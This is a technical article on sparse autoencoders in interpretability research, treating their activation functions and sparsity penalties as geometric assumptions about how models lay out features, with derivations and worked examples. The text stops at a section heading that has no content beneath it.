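# Sparse autoencoder activation functions and sparsity penalties as geometric assumptions

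## What a sparse autoencoder computes and where its assumptions enter

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. At each layer, a language or vision model produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token or image patch. The SAE rewrites that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, drawn from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one property a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script, so that the sum describes what the model has represented at that point.

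SAE designs differ mainly in their activation function, which sets when a direction may enter the sum and how strongly, and their sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of directions. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each design carries an assumption about how a model lays out its concepts, and that switching designs can expose some concepts and hide others.

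### Why anyone decomposes activation vectors

Reading a model neuron by neuron often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so with more than n features, some directions must overlap. Measuring along one direction then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active on the same input. This leakage, called interference, is tolerable as long as overlapping features are rarely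 active together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, it stored more than two, along overlapping directions.

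Recovering the features takes a nonlinear step, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose a layer holds the single number h = f₁ − f₂, where neither feature is ever negative. The standard activation function in this field is the ReLU, max(v, 0). Applied to h, it returns f₁, and applied to −h, it returns f₂, except on inputs where both features are active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that as two features in one dimension become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

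It is less clear how much of this carries over to large trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats it as observed fact because an SAE extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, whose layers have far fewer dimensions. That evidence seems too weak, since a dictionary trained with millions of directions will contain millions of directions whether or not the model uses them. Shi and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence, from a fairly small set of features with human ratings, that the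 angles between related features carry meaning, which would mean that not all overlap is noise.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) makes a more modest case for SAEs by pointing out that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis turned out to be false.

### The equations

Write x for an activation vector with n entries. An SAE with m latents, where m is usually much larger than n, computes a code z and a reconstruction x̂:

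z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. Its linear part, Wx + b, produces one number per latent, the pre-activation, and the activation function g turns the pre-activations into the code. The second line is the decoder, which is linear in every design compared here. Latent i consists of row i of W (its encoder direction), entry i of b, column i of D (its decoder direction) and the value zᵢ. The columns of D form the dictionary. Some papers subtract c from x before encoding. If the encoder bias is unconstrained, this does not change the set of functions the autoencoder can compute, because W(x − c) + b = Wx + (b − Wc).

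Training adjusts W, b, D and c, over a very large sample of activation vectors, to lower

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. S is the sparsity penalty and λ sets its weight. Some designs drop S and impose sparsity through g. Some add an auxiliary term, for example to revive latents that have stopped activating.

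Two measures of sparsity are common in the literature. L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a code, usually reported as an average over inputs. L1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The two can rank codes in opposite orders. For example, (3, 0, 0) has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 3, while (1, 1, 0.5) has an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 2.5. L0 is closer to what people want from a readable explanation, but it is a count, so it gives no gradient to train on. L1 does give a gradient, but it also penalises latents more for having larger values, not just for being non-zero.

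A low L0 and a low reconstruction loss do not guarantee a good dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE, which could assign a latent to every point in the space. It would then reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent but reveal no structure.

If decoder directions could have any length, training would also lower the L1 penalty without making anything sparser. For example, if a ReLU latent has value 2 and a decoder direction of length 1, dividing its encoder row and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its decoder direction by 1,000 reduces the value to 0.002. The latent's L1 penalty falls by the same factor, while L0 and the latent's contribution to x̂ stay the same. Bricken and colleagues therefore hold every decoder direction to unit length. Before each training step, they removed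 the part of the gradient that would change a direction's length, which gave a slightly lower loss than resetting the lengths after the step.

An alternative is to weight each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction, making the penalty Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) notes that rescaling leaves this penalty unchanged, so the constraint becomes unnecessary.

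### A reconstruction by hand

Take two dimensions and three latents, with unit decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity let each encoder row equal the matching decoder direction, with all biases at zero. (Real encoders are free to differ from the dictionary, and do.)

Suppose the model has activated only the feature that lies along d₃, with strength 2, so that x = (1.2, 1.6). The pre-activations are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. All three are positive, so a ReLU lets all three through, and the reconstruction is

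1.2(1, 0) + 1.6(0, 1) + 2(0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2)

This reconstruction is twice x, with a squared error of 4. The first two values come entirely from interference. Lowering every bias by 1.6 removes them, but it also cuts the third latent from 2 to 0.4, and the squared error is still 2.56. Zeroing every pre-activation below 1.7 and leaving the rest unchanged gives the code (0, 0, 2), which reconstructs x exactly. Keeping only the largest pre-activation gives the same code.

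Adding the first feature at strength 1 gives x = (2.2, 1.6) and pre-activations of 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6. The 1.7 threshold again selects the right latents, the first and third, but their values are too high because each includes 0.6 times the other feature's strength: 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2 and 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. The reconstruction therefore overshoots to (3.76, 2.08), whereas the code (1, 0, 2) would reconstruct x exactly.

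### Four places where an assumption enters

All five designs assume an additive decoder, so that assumption cannot explain the differences between them. The assumptions that matter for comparing them come from the restriction to non-negative activations, the rule for when a latent activates, the sparsity penalty on active latents, and the one-layer encoder.

Non-negativity means that a feature can push the activation vector only one way along its direction. A scale with two poles, say from hostile to friendly, would need two latents. The restriction also rules out some codes that reconstruct the input. For x = (2.2, 1.6), exactly three codes with two active latents reconstruct the vector without error: (1, 0, 2), (2.2, 1.6, 0) and roughly (0, −1.33, 3.67). Requiring non-negative values removes the last. All five designs accept this restriction. Gao and colleagues add a ReLU to TopK to guarantee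 it, but report that training looks the same without one because the largest pre-activations are almost always positive.

The switching rule determines which of the pre-activations 1.2, 1.6 and 2 stay non-zero. Zero is the right cut-off only if interference rarely pushes an inactive latent above zero. A fixed positive threshold requires real contributions to be larger than the interference. Keeping the k largest requires the number of active features to be about the same on every input. Each rule gives every latent a receptive field, the region of activation space in which it is non-zero, and the geometric assumptions concern the shape of that region.

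When several codes reconstruct a vector equally well, the sparsity penalty determines which one has the lowest loss. For example, the vector (1.2, 1.6) could come from feature 3 alone at strength 2, or from features 1 and 2 together at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. The code with a single latent has both the lower L0 (1 against 2) and the lower L1 (2 against 2.8), so either penalty selects it, regardless of which features the model actually used.

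Bricken and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in practice. They expected one latent for "the" and another for physics, but found hundreds of latents for "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in physics text. They considered that their L1 penalty might be pushing too hard towards sparsity, but also argued that the model may really represent such combinations separately, because doing so lets it make sharper predictions about the next word. The reconstruction loss cannot show which explanation is right, though they leaned towards the second as at least part of the answer.

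An L1 penalty reduces the value of a latent even when the latent should be active, an effect called shrinkage. An L0 penalty doesn't cause shrinkage because it is the same for any non-zero value.

Finding the sparsest code that fits a given vector is NP-hard in its exact form, so sparse coding methods approximate the answer by running a separate optimisation for each input. An SAE's encoder instead makes one linear pass and applies g. In the worked example, this chose the right latents for (2.2, 1.6) but got their values wrong. The amortization gap is what an SAE loses by using one fixed encoder instead of optimising for each input. Theory suggests that the difference between the two methods can be large. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map able to read back every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number active, while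 sparse optimisation can manage with a width that grows linearly, up to a logarithmic factor.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker method because it scales to billions of activation vectors, and because they worried that stronger algorithms might recover features the model itself cannot access. The worry is fair, since the model's next layer also has to work with linear maps and simple nonlinearities. But choosing the encoder for this reason adds a further assumption that the model does not use features a single layer cannot recover.

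### The 2023 design and its successors

Bricken and colleagues introduced the design that later SAEs modify. They used a ReLU for g, an L1 penalty for S, unit-length decoder directions, and separate weights for the encoder and decoder. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, and most of their analysis concerns one SAE with 4,096 latents. They periodically reset latents that had stopped activating, pointing them at inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

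One of their latents was active mostly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose to 98% where the latent's value was above 5 and fell to 25% where it was barely active. Small values were therefore a much less reliable sign of Arabic script than large ones. This is what one would expect if a cut-off at zero lets interference through, although the percentages alone don't prove that interference was the cause.

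Four designs from 2024 change the switching rule, the penalty or both. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced the gated SAE, which computes whether a latent is on separately from how large it is. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent a learned threshold. Gao and colleagues kept a fixed number of latents active for each input, an idea from Makhzani and Frey (2013). *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) fixes only the total number across a batch of inputs.

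| Design | Year | A latent is on when | What makes the code sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 2023 | its pre-activation is above zero | L1 penalty on the code |
| Gated | 2024 | its gate's pre-activation is above zero | L1 penalty on the gate's positive pre-activations |
| JumpReLU | 2024 | its pre-activation is above its own learned threshold | L0 penalty, trained with approximate gradients |
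| TopK | 2024 | its pre-activation is among the k largest for that input | the fixed k; no penalty |
| BatchTopK | 2024 | its pre-activation is among the N × k largest in a batch of N inputs | the fixed average k; no penalty |

Three of the five designs in the table are trained differently but all end up, in use, as a linear map followed by a threshold. With its usual weight sharing, a gated encoder computes the same kind of function as JumpReLU, and Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with a single fixed threshold after training.

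## How to read the geometric assumption off an activation function

In sparse coding, preferences about codes are explicit in the objective function that the chosen code must minimise. An SAE's activation function is written only as a rule for changing pre-activations, but two papers from 2025 show that common activation functions are solutions to small optimisation problems. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives them from one step of a sparse coding algorithm, and Hindupur and colleagues derive them from projection onto a set of allowed codes. The two derivations agree on TopK, differ slightly on ReLU and differ more on JumpReLU.

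### One step of sparse coding

For a fixed dictionary D and decoder bias c, sparse coding looks for the code z that minimises

½‖x − (Dz + c)‖² + λR(z)

Here R is a cost on codes that also rules out negative entries. A standard way to solve the problem is the proximal gradient method, which alternates two moves. It shifts z downhill on the reconstruction error, and then it corrects the result to take account of R. The correction is known as the proximal operator. Given a vector u, it returns the v that minimises

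½‖v − u‖² + λR(v)

so v stays close to u but pays for the latents it uses.

Suppose the method starts from z = 0 with a step size of 1. The gradient of the reconstruction error at zero is −Dᵀ(x − c), so the downhill move lands on Dᵀ(x − c), and the correction gives

z = prox(Dᵀx − Dᵀc)

This already has the form of an encoder, with a linear map, a constant and a nonlinear function. Zhu and colleagues then replace Dᵀ with a separately trained matrix W, and −Dᵀc with a trained bias b, which gives z = prox(Wx + b). The proximal operator is the activation function g, so choosing R fixes g.

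The L1 and L0 penalties are both sums over latents, so the problem splits into a separate one for each latent, with pre-activation u and value z ≥ 0.

Under an L1 penalty, the latent z ≥ 0 minimises ½(z − u)² + λz. The derivative, z − u + λ, is zero at z = u − λ, so the minimum is at z = max(u − λ, 0), which is a ReLU shifted by λ. The shift acts as a negative bias, so a trained SAE can absorb it into b.

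Under an L0 cost, any non-zero value costs λ regardless of its size. If the latent is on, its best value is u itself, for a total cost of λ. If it is off, the cost is ½u². Being on is cheaper when ½u² > λ, which means u > √(2λ). That is JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ), so λ = 0.125 corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. (The ½ in front of the squared error affects these numbers. Without it, the threshold would be √λ and the L1 shift would be λ/2.)

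If the code can have at most k non-zero entries and there is no other penalty, each positive pre-activation u that it leaves out adds ½u² to the total. TopK minimizes this total by keeping the k largest pre-activations at full value and setting the rest to zero.

The single step would solve the sparse coding problem exactly if the dictionary's directions were perpendicular unit vectors, because the best value for each latent would then not depend on the others. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions can't meet that condition. The full algorithm handles the overlap by repeating the step, each time on the part of x that the current code leaves unexplained. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE's encoder as a single forward pass that stands in for these repetitions. So the derivation shows which objective an activation function is consistent with, but it does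 not show that a trained SAE minimises that objective, especially once training can move W away from Dᵀ.

In practice, JumpReLU SAEs also depart from the derivation by learning a separate threshold for each latent, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does for the Qwen3 language models. A single λ would give every latent the same threshold. In the derivation, a latent with threshold θ incurs a penalty of θ²/2 when active, so doubling the threshold quadruples the penalty. The training loss, however, applies the same λ to every active latent. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by noting that the λ in the activation function and the λ in the loss can differ.

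### Projection onto a set of allowed codes

Hindupur and colleagues start from a set S of allowed codes. Given a vector of pre-activations v, their activation function returns the point of S nearest to v:

g(v) = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

If S is the set of all codes with no negative entries, g is the ReLU. If the codes in S must also have at most k non-zero entries, g is TopK. For example, the point nearest to v = (2, −1, 0.5) is (2, 0, 0.5) in the ReLU's set and (2, 0, 0) in TopK's set with k = 1.

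Training an SAE is then a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another. The outer problem minimises the usual reconstruction loss and sparsity penalty. The inner problem constrains the code for x to be the point of S nearest to Wx + b. This constraint causes the amortization gap, because the same W and b determine the codes for all inputs.

The two accounts agree on TopK. A hard limit is the same as a penalty that is zero inside S and infinite outside it, and Zhu and colleagues point out that their proximal step for TopK is a projection. For ReLU, the accounts differ in where they place the L1 penalty. The proximal account includes it in the activation function as the shift λ, while the projection account uses a plain ReLU and leaves L1 to the training loss. With a trainable bias, both encoders can compute the same functions.

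JumpReLU can be written as a single proximal operation, but no single projection can produce it. A projection leaves points already in its set unchanged, so S would have to consist of exactly the values that JumpReLU leaves unchanged, which are zero and everything above θ. With θ = 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.3 is closer to 0.5 than to 0, so a projection would return 0.5, while JumpReLU returns 0. A projection onto S would switch at θ/2. Moving the switch up to θ requires a penalty on nonzero outputs, and a projection can't penalize one allowed point more than another.

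Hindupur and colleagues therefore write JumpReLU as a sum of two pieces:

JumpReLU(v) = ReLU(v − θ) + θH(v − θ)

H is a step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The ReLU and H each apply a projection after a shift. The ReLU projects onto the non-negative codes, and H projects onto the corners of the unit cube, where every coordinate is 0 or 1.

The two accounts group the designs differently. Zhu and colleagues put JumpReLU with TopK because both come from limiting L0, and suggest that this explains why both outperform ReLU. This is plausible but incomplete, because the derivation takes the pre-activations as given, while the reported comparisons use encoders that training shaped in different ways. Hindupur and colleagues put JumpReLU with ReLU because the two divide up activation space in the same way. The first grouping is more useful for judging what a latent's value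 means, and the second for judging which inputs a latent can pick out.

### Receptive fields of ReLU and JumpReLU

Write wᵢ for row i of W. Under a ReLU, latent i's receptive field (the region where zᵢ > 0) is

wᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0

which is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to wᵢ. Under JumpReLU, the condition is wᵢ·x + bᵢ > θᵢ, which is also a half-space. Its boundary lies at a signed distance of (θᵢ − bᵢ)/‖wᵢ‖ from the origin, measured along wᵢ. A ReLU latent with bias bᵢ − θᵢ has the same receptive field, so a threshold doesn't give JumpReLU any regions that ReLU lacks. The values differ, though. Just past the boundary, the ReLU latent has a value near zero, and the JumpReLU latent has a value near θᵢ.

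To turn the shape of a latent's receptive field into an assumption about the data, Hindupur and colleagues add the premise that each latent should be active on one concept and nothing else. The receptive field then has to contain every input with the concept and none without it. The half-space of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent can do this only if a flat boundary separates inputs with the concept from the rest, so using either function assumes that concepts are linearly separable.

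Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) turn this into an exact condition in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and take its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the set. One ReLU latent can separate the concept if and only if the concept's hull does not meet the hull of the remaining inputs or that hull's boundary. Suppose a layer represents weak, medium and strong sentiment as three clusters at increasing distances along one direction. A single latent can separate the strong cluster, but not the medium one, which lies between the other two.

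Two latents together can isolate the medium cluster. One is active beyond the weak cluster, and the other points the opposite way and is active up to the strong cluster, so both are active only in between. The condition for a combination of latents is weaker than for a single latent. The concept's hull must not contain any of the other inputs, or points that they come arbitrarily close to. These results show only that such latents exist, and training may not find them. Still, they suggest that the linear separability assumption depends partly on the demand for one latent per concept, as well as on the activation function.

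In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a summary of their own work, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write that a latent will never activate for a concept that lies outside the bounds set by the projection. The half-space argument does not support this stronger claim. A latent whose half-space covers the medium cluster is active on all of it, but also on a neighbouring cluster. In practice, this failure should therefore show up as latents with mixed meanings rather than latents that never activate.

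Half-spaces also extend without limit into regions of activation space that contain no training data. A latent that separates a concept perfectly on the training data can therefore still activate on an unfamiliar, unrelated input that lies on the active side of the boundary.

### Receptive fields of TopK, and when only angle matters

A ReLU latent's state depends only on its own pre-activation. Under TopK it also depends on how the other latents score, and for this reason Zhang and colleagues call ReLU an absolute activation and TopK a relative one. To find the regions, fix a set M of k latents. These are the ones that TopK selects when every latent in M beats every latent outside it:

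(wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (bᵢ − bⱼ) > 0 for all i in M and j not in M

Each of these k(m − k) comparisons defines a half-space, so the region for M is their intersection, which is convex. The receptive field of latent i is the union of the regions for every M that includes i, excluding inputs where the latent's pre-activation is not positive.

If every bias is zero, all of these boundaries pass through the origin. Scaling x by a positive number scales every pre-activation by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. An input's length therefore affects the values of the active latents but not which latents are active, and the regions are cones with their tips at the origin. Hindupur and colleagues call these regions hyperpyramids, because their faces are flat, and conclude that TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle.

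A TopK latent's receptive field is a union of cones that may not include the latent's own encoder direction, so looking only at that direction can be misleading about where the latent is active. For example, suppose k = 2, there are no biases, and there are three encoder directions in the plane: one of length 1 at 0°, and two of length 1.3 at 20° and −20°. For an input at 0°, the pre-activations per unit of input length are 1, 1.22 and 1.22, so the first latent is off. At 60° they are 0.5, 1.00 and 0.23, so it is on. Its receptive field consists of two separate wedges, from about 26° to 90° on either side of its encoder direction. Under ReLU, the same latent would be active over the whole half-plane within 90° of that direction.

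Biases remove the dependence on angle alone. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, show that the regions of a TopK SAE with general biases form a power diagram. An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. A power diagram first subtracts a weight from each squared distance, so a centre with a higher weight claims more space. For TopK, the centres are the encoder directions and the weights are 2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖². Expanding the square shows why:

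‖x − wᵢ‖² − (2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖²) = ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The k latents with the smallest weighted distances are the k with the largest pre-activations, because the ‖x‖² term is the same for every latent. When the biases are unequal, the regions are convex polyhedra whose boundaries need not meet at a common point, and scaling up an input without changing its direction can move it from one region into another.

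Two kinds of bias preserve the cones. If all the biases are equal, they cancel in every comparison. A shared negative bias can still switch off latents on short inputs, though, through the ReLU that usually accompanies TopK. If the SAE subtracts a vector c before encoding, as TopK implementations typically do, the tips of the cones move from the origin to c, and the relevant angles are measured from c. Subtracting c allows a much smaller range of biases than a general encoder bias b, since c has only n entries and b has m. One way to tell whether a particular TopK SAE ignores input length is therefore to check whether it has a separate encoder bias.

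TopK activates a fixed number of latents, k, on every input, so it also assumes that each concept varies along about k directions. It can't fully represent a concept that varies along more, and it has more latents than it needs for one that varies along fewer. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more latents on some inputs than on others. Hindupur and colleagues test this difference with concepts of unequal dimension.

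### The thresholded ray

The assumptions so far have been about regions, but the decoder adds one about what a feature contributes to x. Under the thresholded ray assumption, each feature has a fixed unit direction d and a minimum strength s_min > 0. On every input, the feature contributes s·d, where either s = 0 or s ≥ s_min.

The fixed direction comes from the linear decoder that all five designs share. Budd and colleagues compare SAEs with the most accurate scheme that is linear (plus a constant) within each region. That scheme fits principal directions separately in each region, so the directions in one region are unrelated to those in another. An SAE reuses one dictionary everywhere, which loses some accuracy. In a small test on 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters, TopK SAEs had a higher error than fitting separate directions to each cluster, but a lower error than replacing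 each point with its cluster's centre.

All five designs also impose non-negativity. To describe the problem that gated SAEs address, Rajamanoharan and colleagues write an activation vector as a constant plus a sum of unit directions with non-negative coefficients. This formula includes the first two parts of the assumption but not the gap. Some later designs drop non-negativity. The AbsTopK design of Zhu and colleagues keeps the k pre-activations largest in absolute value, so one latent can represent both ends of a scale.

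The designs differ in whether they impose a gap between zero and the smallest positive value a latent can take. JumpReLU gives each latent its own gap, because a latent can't take a value between 0 and its threshold. Gated SAEs can do the same. BatchTopK imposes a single gap on all latents once its users have replaced the batch rule with a fixed threshold. ReLU imposes no gap, because a latent's value can be as close to zero as you like. TopK has no fixed gap either, because the smallest value it lets through is the k-th largest pre-activation, which may be substantial on one input and tiny on another.

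A histogram of a JumpReLU latent's values always has a gap between zero and the threshold, because the activation function sets everything below the threshold to zero. This gap is therefore not evidence of a gap in the model's own representation. The pre-activations are more informative. If the feature follows a thresholded ray, they should form two groups with few values in between. If the feature varies continuously, as the formality of a text might, the threshold cuts through the middle of a single group.

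Why a gap helps can be shown with a short calculation. Suppose an encoder direction is aligned with its feature, so that the feature adds exactly s to its own latent's pre-activation, and suppose interference adds at most I in either direction. When the feature is absent, the pre-activation is at most I. When the feature is present, the pre-activation is at least s_min − I. A threshold θ classifies every input correctly if

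I ≤ θ < s_min − I

and such a θ exists only if s_min is more than twice I. With interference of up to 0.3, for example, the weakest real contribution must exceed 0.6.

This requirement is older than SAEs for language models. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) analyses data in which k features are active at a time, each with a strength between a₁ and a₂. To guarantee that the right latents are positive, the proof needs a₁ to exceed the noise plus a bound on the interference:

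a₂√(μ²k²/n + kδ²)

Here n is the dimension of x, μ measures the overlap between the true directions, and δ is the distance between each encoder direction and the true one. With a perfect encoder (δ = 0), μ = 1, n = 512 and k = 20, the bound is 0.88a₂, so before accounting for noise and biases, the weakest contribution would have to be at least 88% as strong as the strongest. That would be a very restrictive assumption about a language model. But the bound covers the worst case, where the interference from every overlap has the same sign, and on real inputs much of it probably cancels.

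*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes how to generate data that fits the assumption exactly. Each feature is independently on or off, and an active feature has strength c_min plus a random amount from an exponential distribution. Every feature follows a thresholded ray when c_min > 0. Setting c_min to 0 removes the gap but keeps the other two parts of the assumption, so varying c_min would be a clean way to test how much a design depends on the gap.

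A contribution of s·d also implies that doubling the strength should double the latent's value. A ReLU with a negative bias breaks this proportion. With a bias of −1, strengths of 2 and 4 become values of 1 and 3. *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (2014) proposed using a bias to help decide whether a unit is active but leaving it out of the unit's value. JumpReLU also keeps values proportional to strength if its encoder bias is zero, because the threshold only determines whether a latent is active. A non-zero bias shifts the active values by a constant.

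### Three directions and two inputs

In a two-dimensional example, three encoder directions of unit length point at 0°, 120° and 240°, with matching decoder directions and no biases. The JumpReLU threshold is 0.5, and TopK uses k = 1. Under ReLU, each latent's receptive field is a half-plane centred on its direction. Under JumpReLU, each half-plane moves outwards by 0.5, which leaves a triangle around the origin where no latent is active. Under TopK, the plane splits into three wedges of 120°.

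Suppose two inputs both point at 40°, one of length 0.8 and one of length 3.2. Each pre-activation is the input's length times the cosine of the angle between the input and the encoder direction.

| Input length | Pre-activations (0°, 120°, 240°) | Active under ReLU | Active under JumpReLU | Active under TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.61, 0.14, −0.75 | 0° and 120° | 0° | 0° |
| 3.2 | 2.45, 0.56, −3.01 | 0° and 120° | 0° and 120° | 0° |

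With no biases, ReLU and TopK select latents by angle alone, so each selects the same latents for both inputs, but JumpReLU's selection also depends on the input's length. The 120° latent stays off until the length reaches about 2.88, then turns on with a value of 0.5. The reconstruction jumps at that point, whereas a ReLU SAE's reconstruction changes smoothly. The squared error is 25% of the input's squared length with both latents active and 41% with one.

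Which latents should be active depends on how the inputs arose. Suppose two features produced them, one along 0° and one along 120°. Strengths of 0.91 and 0.59 reconstruct the shorter input exactly, so ReLU activates the right latents and TopK misses one. JumpReLU also misses it, even though 0.59 is above the threshold of 0.5, because the threshold applies to the pre-activation. That is only 0.14, since the stronger feature points partly away from 120° and lowers it. Suppose instead that only the 0° feature was present, and the rest of the vector is noise or belongs to a feature that the dictionary lacks. Then only one latent should be active for each input, which is the case for both inputs with TopK but only for the shorter one with JumpReLU.

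A single bias is enough to make TopK's selection depend on the input's length. If the 120° latent has a bias of 0.6, its pre-activation is now higher than the other latent's on the short input (0.74 against 0.61) but lower on the long one (1.16 against 2.45). The order switches at a length of about 1.01.

### What each design requires of the data

Gated SAEs usually have tied weights, and in that form their latents have half-space receptive fields, as JumpReLU latents do. During training, BatchTopK projects a whole batch at once onto sets of N non-negative codes with at most N × k non-zero entries in total. Whether a latent is active on one input therefore depends on the other inputs in the batch, so the latent has no fixed receptive field. Once a single threshold replaces the batch rule, its receptive field is a half-space.

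The last column of the table gives the conditions under which one latent can be active on one feature and nothing else.

| Design | Receptive field of a latent | What the data must look like |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Half-space | A flat boundary separates inputs with the feature from those without it; no minimum strength |
| Gated | Half-space (with tied weights) | As for JumpReLU |
| JumpReLU | Half-space, with its own threshold | A flat boundary as for ReLU, and a minimum strength for each feature that stands clear of interference |
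| TopK | Union of cones with a shared tip if there is no encoder bias; otherwise a union of convex polyhedra | Features differ in angle as seen from the tip (with encoder biases, length matters too), and about k are active on every input |
| BatchTopK | No fixed region in training; a half-space in use | As for JumpReLU, but with one minimum latent value for all features; the number active can vary around an average of k |

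## The L1 penalty: deriving and measuring the shrinkage of feature magnitudes

Among the five designs, only ReLU with L1 applies its penalty to the latent values that the decoder uses. The reconstruction loss pulls each value towards the feature's true strength and the penalty pulls it towards zero, so the trained value ends up between the two. When a single latent is active, a short calculation gives the size of this shrinkage. Measuring it in a trained SAE is harder, because reconstructions can also be too small for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

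### One latent

Suppose a feature is present with strength a, its latent has a unit decoder direction pointing exactly along it, and no other latent is active. If the latent's value is f, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf

Setting the derivative to zero, as in the proximal derivation, gives f = a − λ/2, or zero whenever a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, three features of different strengths come out like this:

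| True strength | Latent value | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17% |

The penalty shrinks every surviving feature by the same amount, so weak features shrink by the largest proportion. For the feature of strength 1, the correct value gives a loss of 1, all from the penalty. A value of 0.5 gives a lower loss of 0.75, with 0.25 from squared error and 0.5 from the penalty.

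The shrinkage doesn't depend on how often the feature occurs. If the feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, the average loss is p times the expression above, and multiplying by p doesn't move the minimum.

The shift depends on how the loss is written. Halving the squared error, as that derivation did, changes the shift to λ. Some implementations divide the squared error by n, the number of entries in x, which makes the shift nλ/2, so even a small λ can cause a large shift. Rajamanoharan and colleagues divide by n and, for some of their L1 SAEs, also by the average length of the activation vectors. Values of λ from different papers are therefore not comparable until they are converted to the same loss.

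A ReLU encoder can produce exactly these values if its bias is −λ/2. With a bias of zero, it could only multiply every strength by the same factor. If strengths of 1 and 3 are equally common and λ = 1, the best factor is 0.8, which gives values of 0.8 and 2.4. Trained encoders have biases, so a constant shift is the better first guess for the shrinkage.

### What L1 assumes about strengths

Minimising squared error plus λf gives the most probable strength when errors are Gaussian and strengths are exponentially distributed. The exponential distribution is highest at zero and falls steadily, so using an L1 penalty amounts to assuming that weak contributions are more common than strong ones. If features instead follow thresholded rays, those many tiny contributions do not exist, but L1 still shrinks every real contribution as if they did.

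Lowering λ reduces the shrinkage but makes the codes denser, because in a ReLU encoder the same bias keeps latents off and lowers the values of those that are on. Suppose interference can raise a latent's pre-activation by as much as 0.3 when its feature is absent. A bias of −0.3 keeps the latent off on those inputs, but also lowers its value by 0.3 whenever the feature is present. A bias of −0.15 halves that reduction, but interference between 0.15 and 0.3 then produces small, spurious activations, which raise L0.

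One workaround is to train with a low λ and discard the small values afterwards. Gao and colleagues found that this sometimes gave a better balance of reconstruction and sparsity than training with a higher λ to reach a similar L0.

### Overlapping directions

The result for one latent carries over exactly to several only if their decoder directions are perpendicular. Take two active latents whose unit directions have inner product c. Minimising the loss over both values at once shows that each loses

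λ / (2(1 + c))

In the earlier example with x = (2.2, 1.6), the two features had strengths 1 and 2, and their directions had an inner product of 0.6. With λ = 1, the best values are 0.69 and 1.69, so each latent shrinks by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The shrinkage is greater than 0.5 when the directions point partly away from each other. With c = −0.6, the formula gives a shrinkage of 1.25 for each latent, which is enough to turn off the feature of strength 1.

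So the amount of shrinkage depends on which features occur together and on the angles between them. L1 also favours merging features that often occur together, because one latent along their combined direction has a smaller activation than the sum of their separate activations. These formulas describe the optimal code, which a trained encoder only approximates, so the shrinkage in a real SAE has to be measured.

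### The relative reconstruction bias

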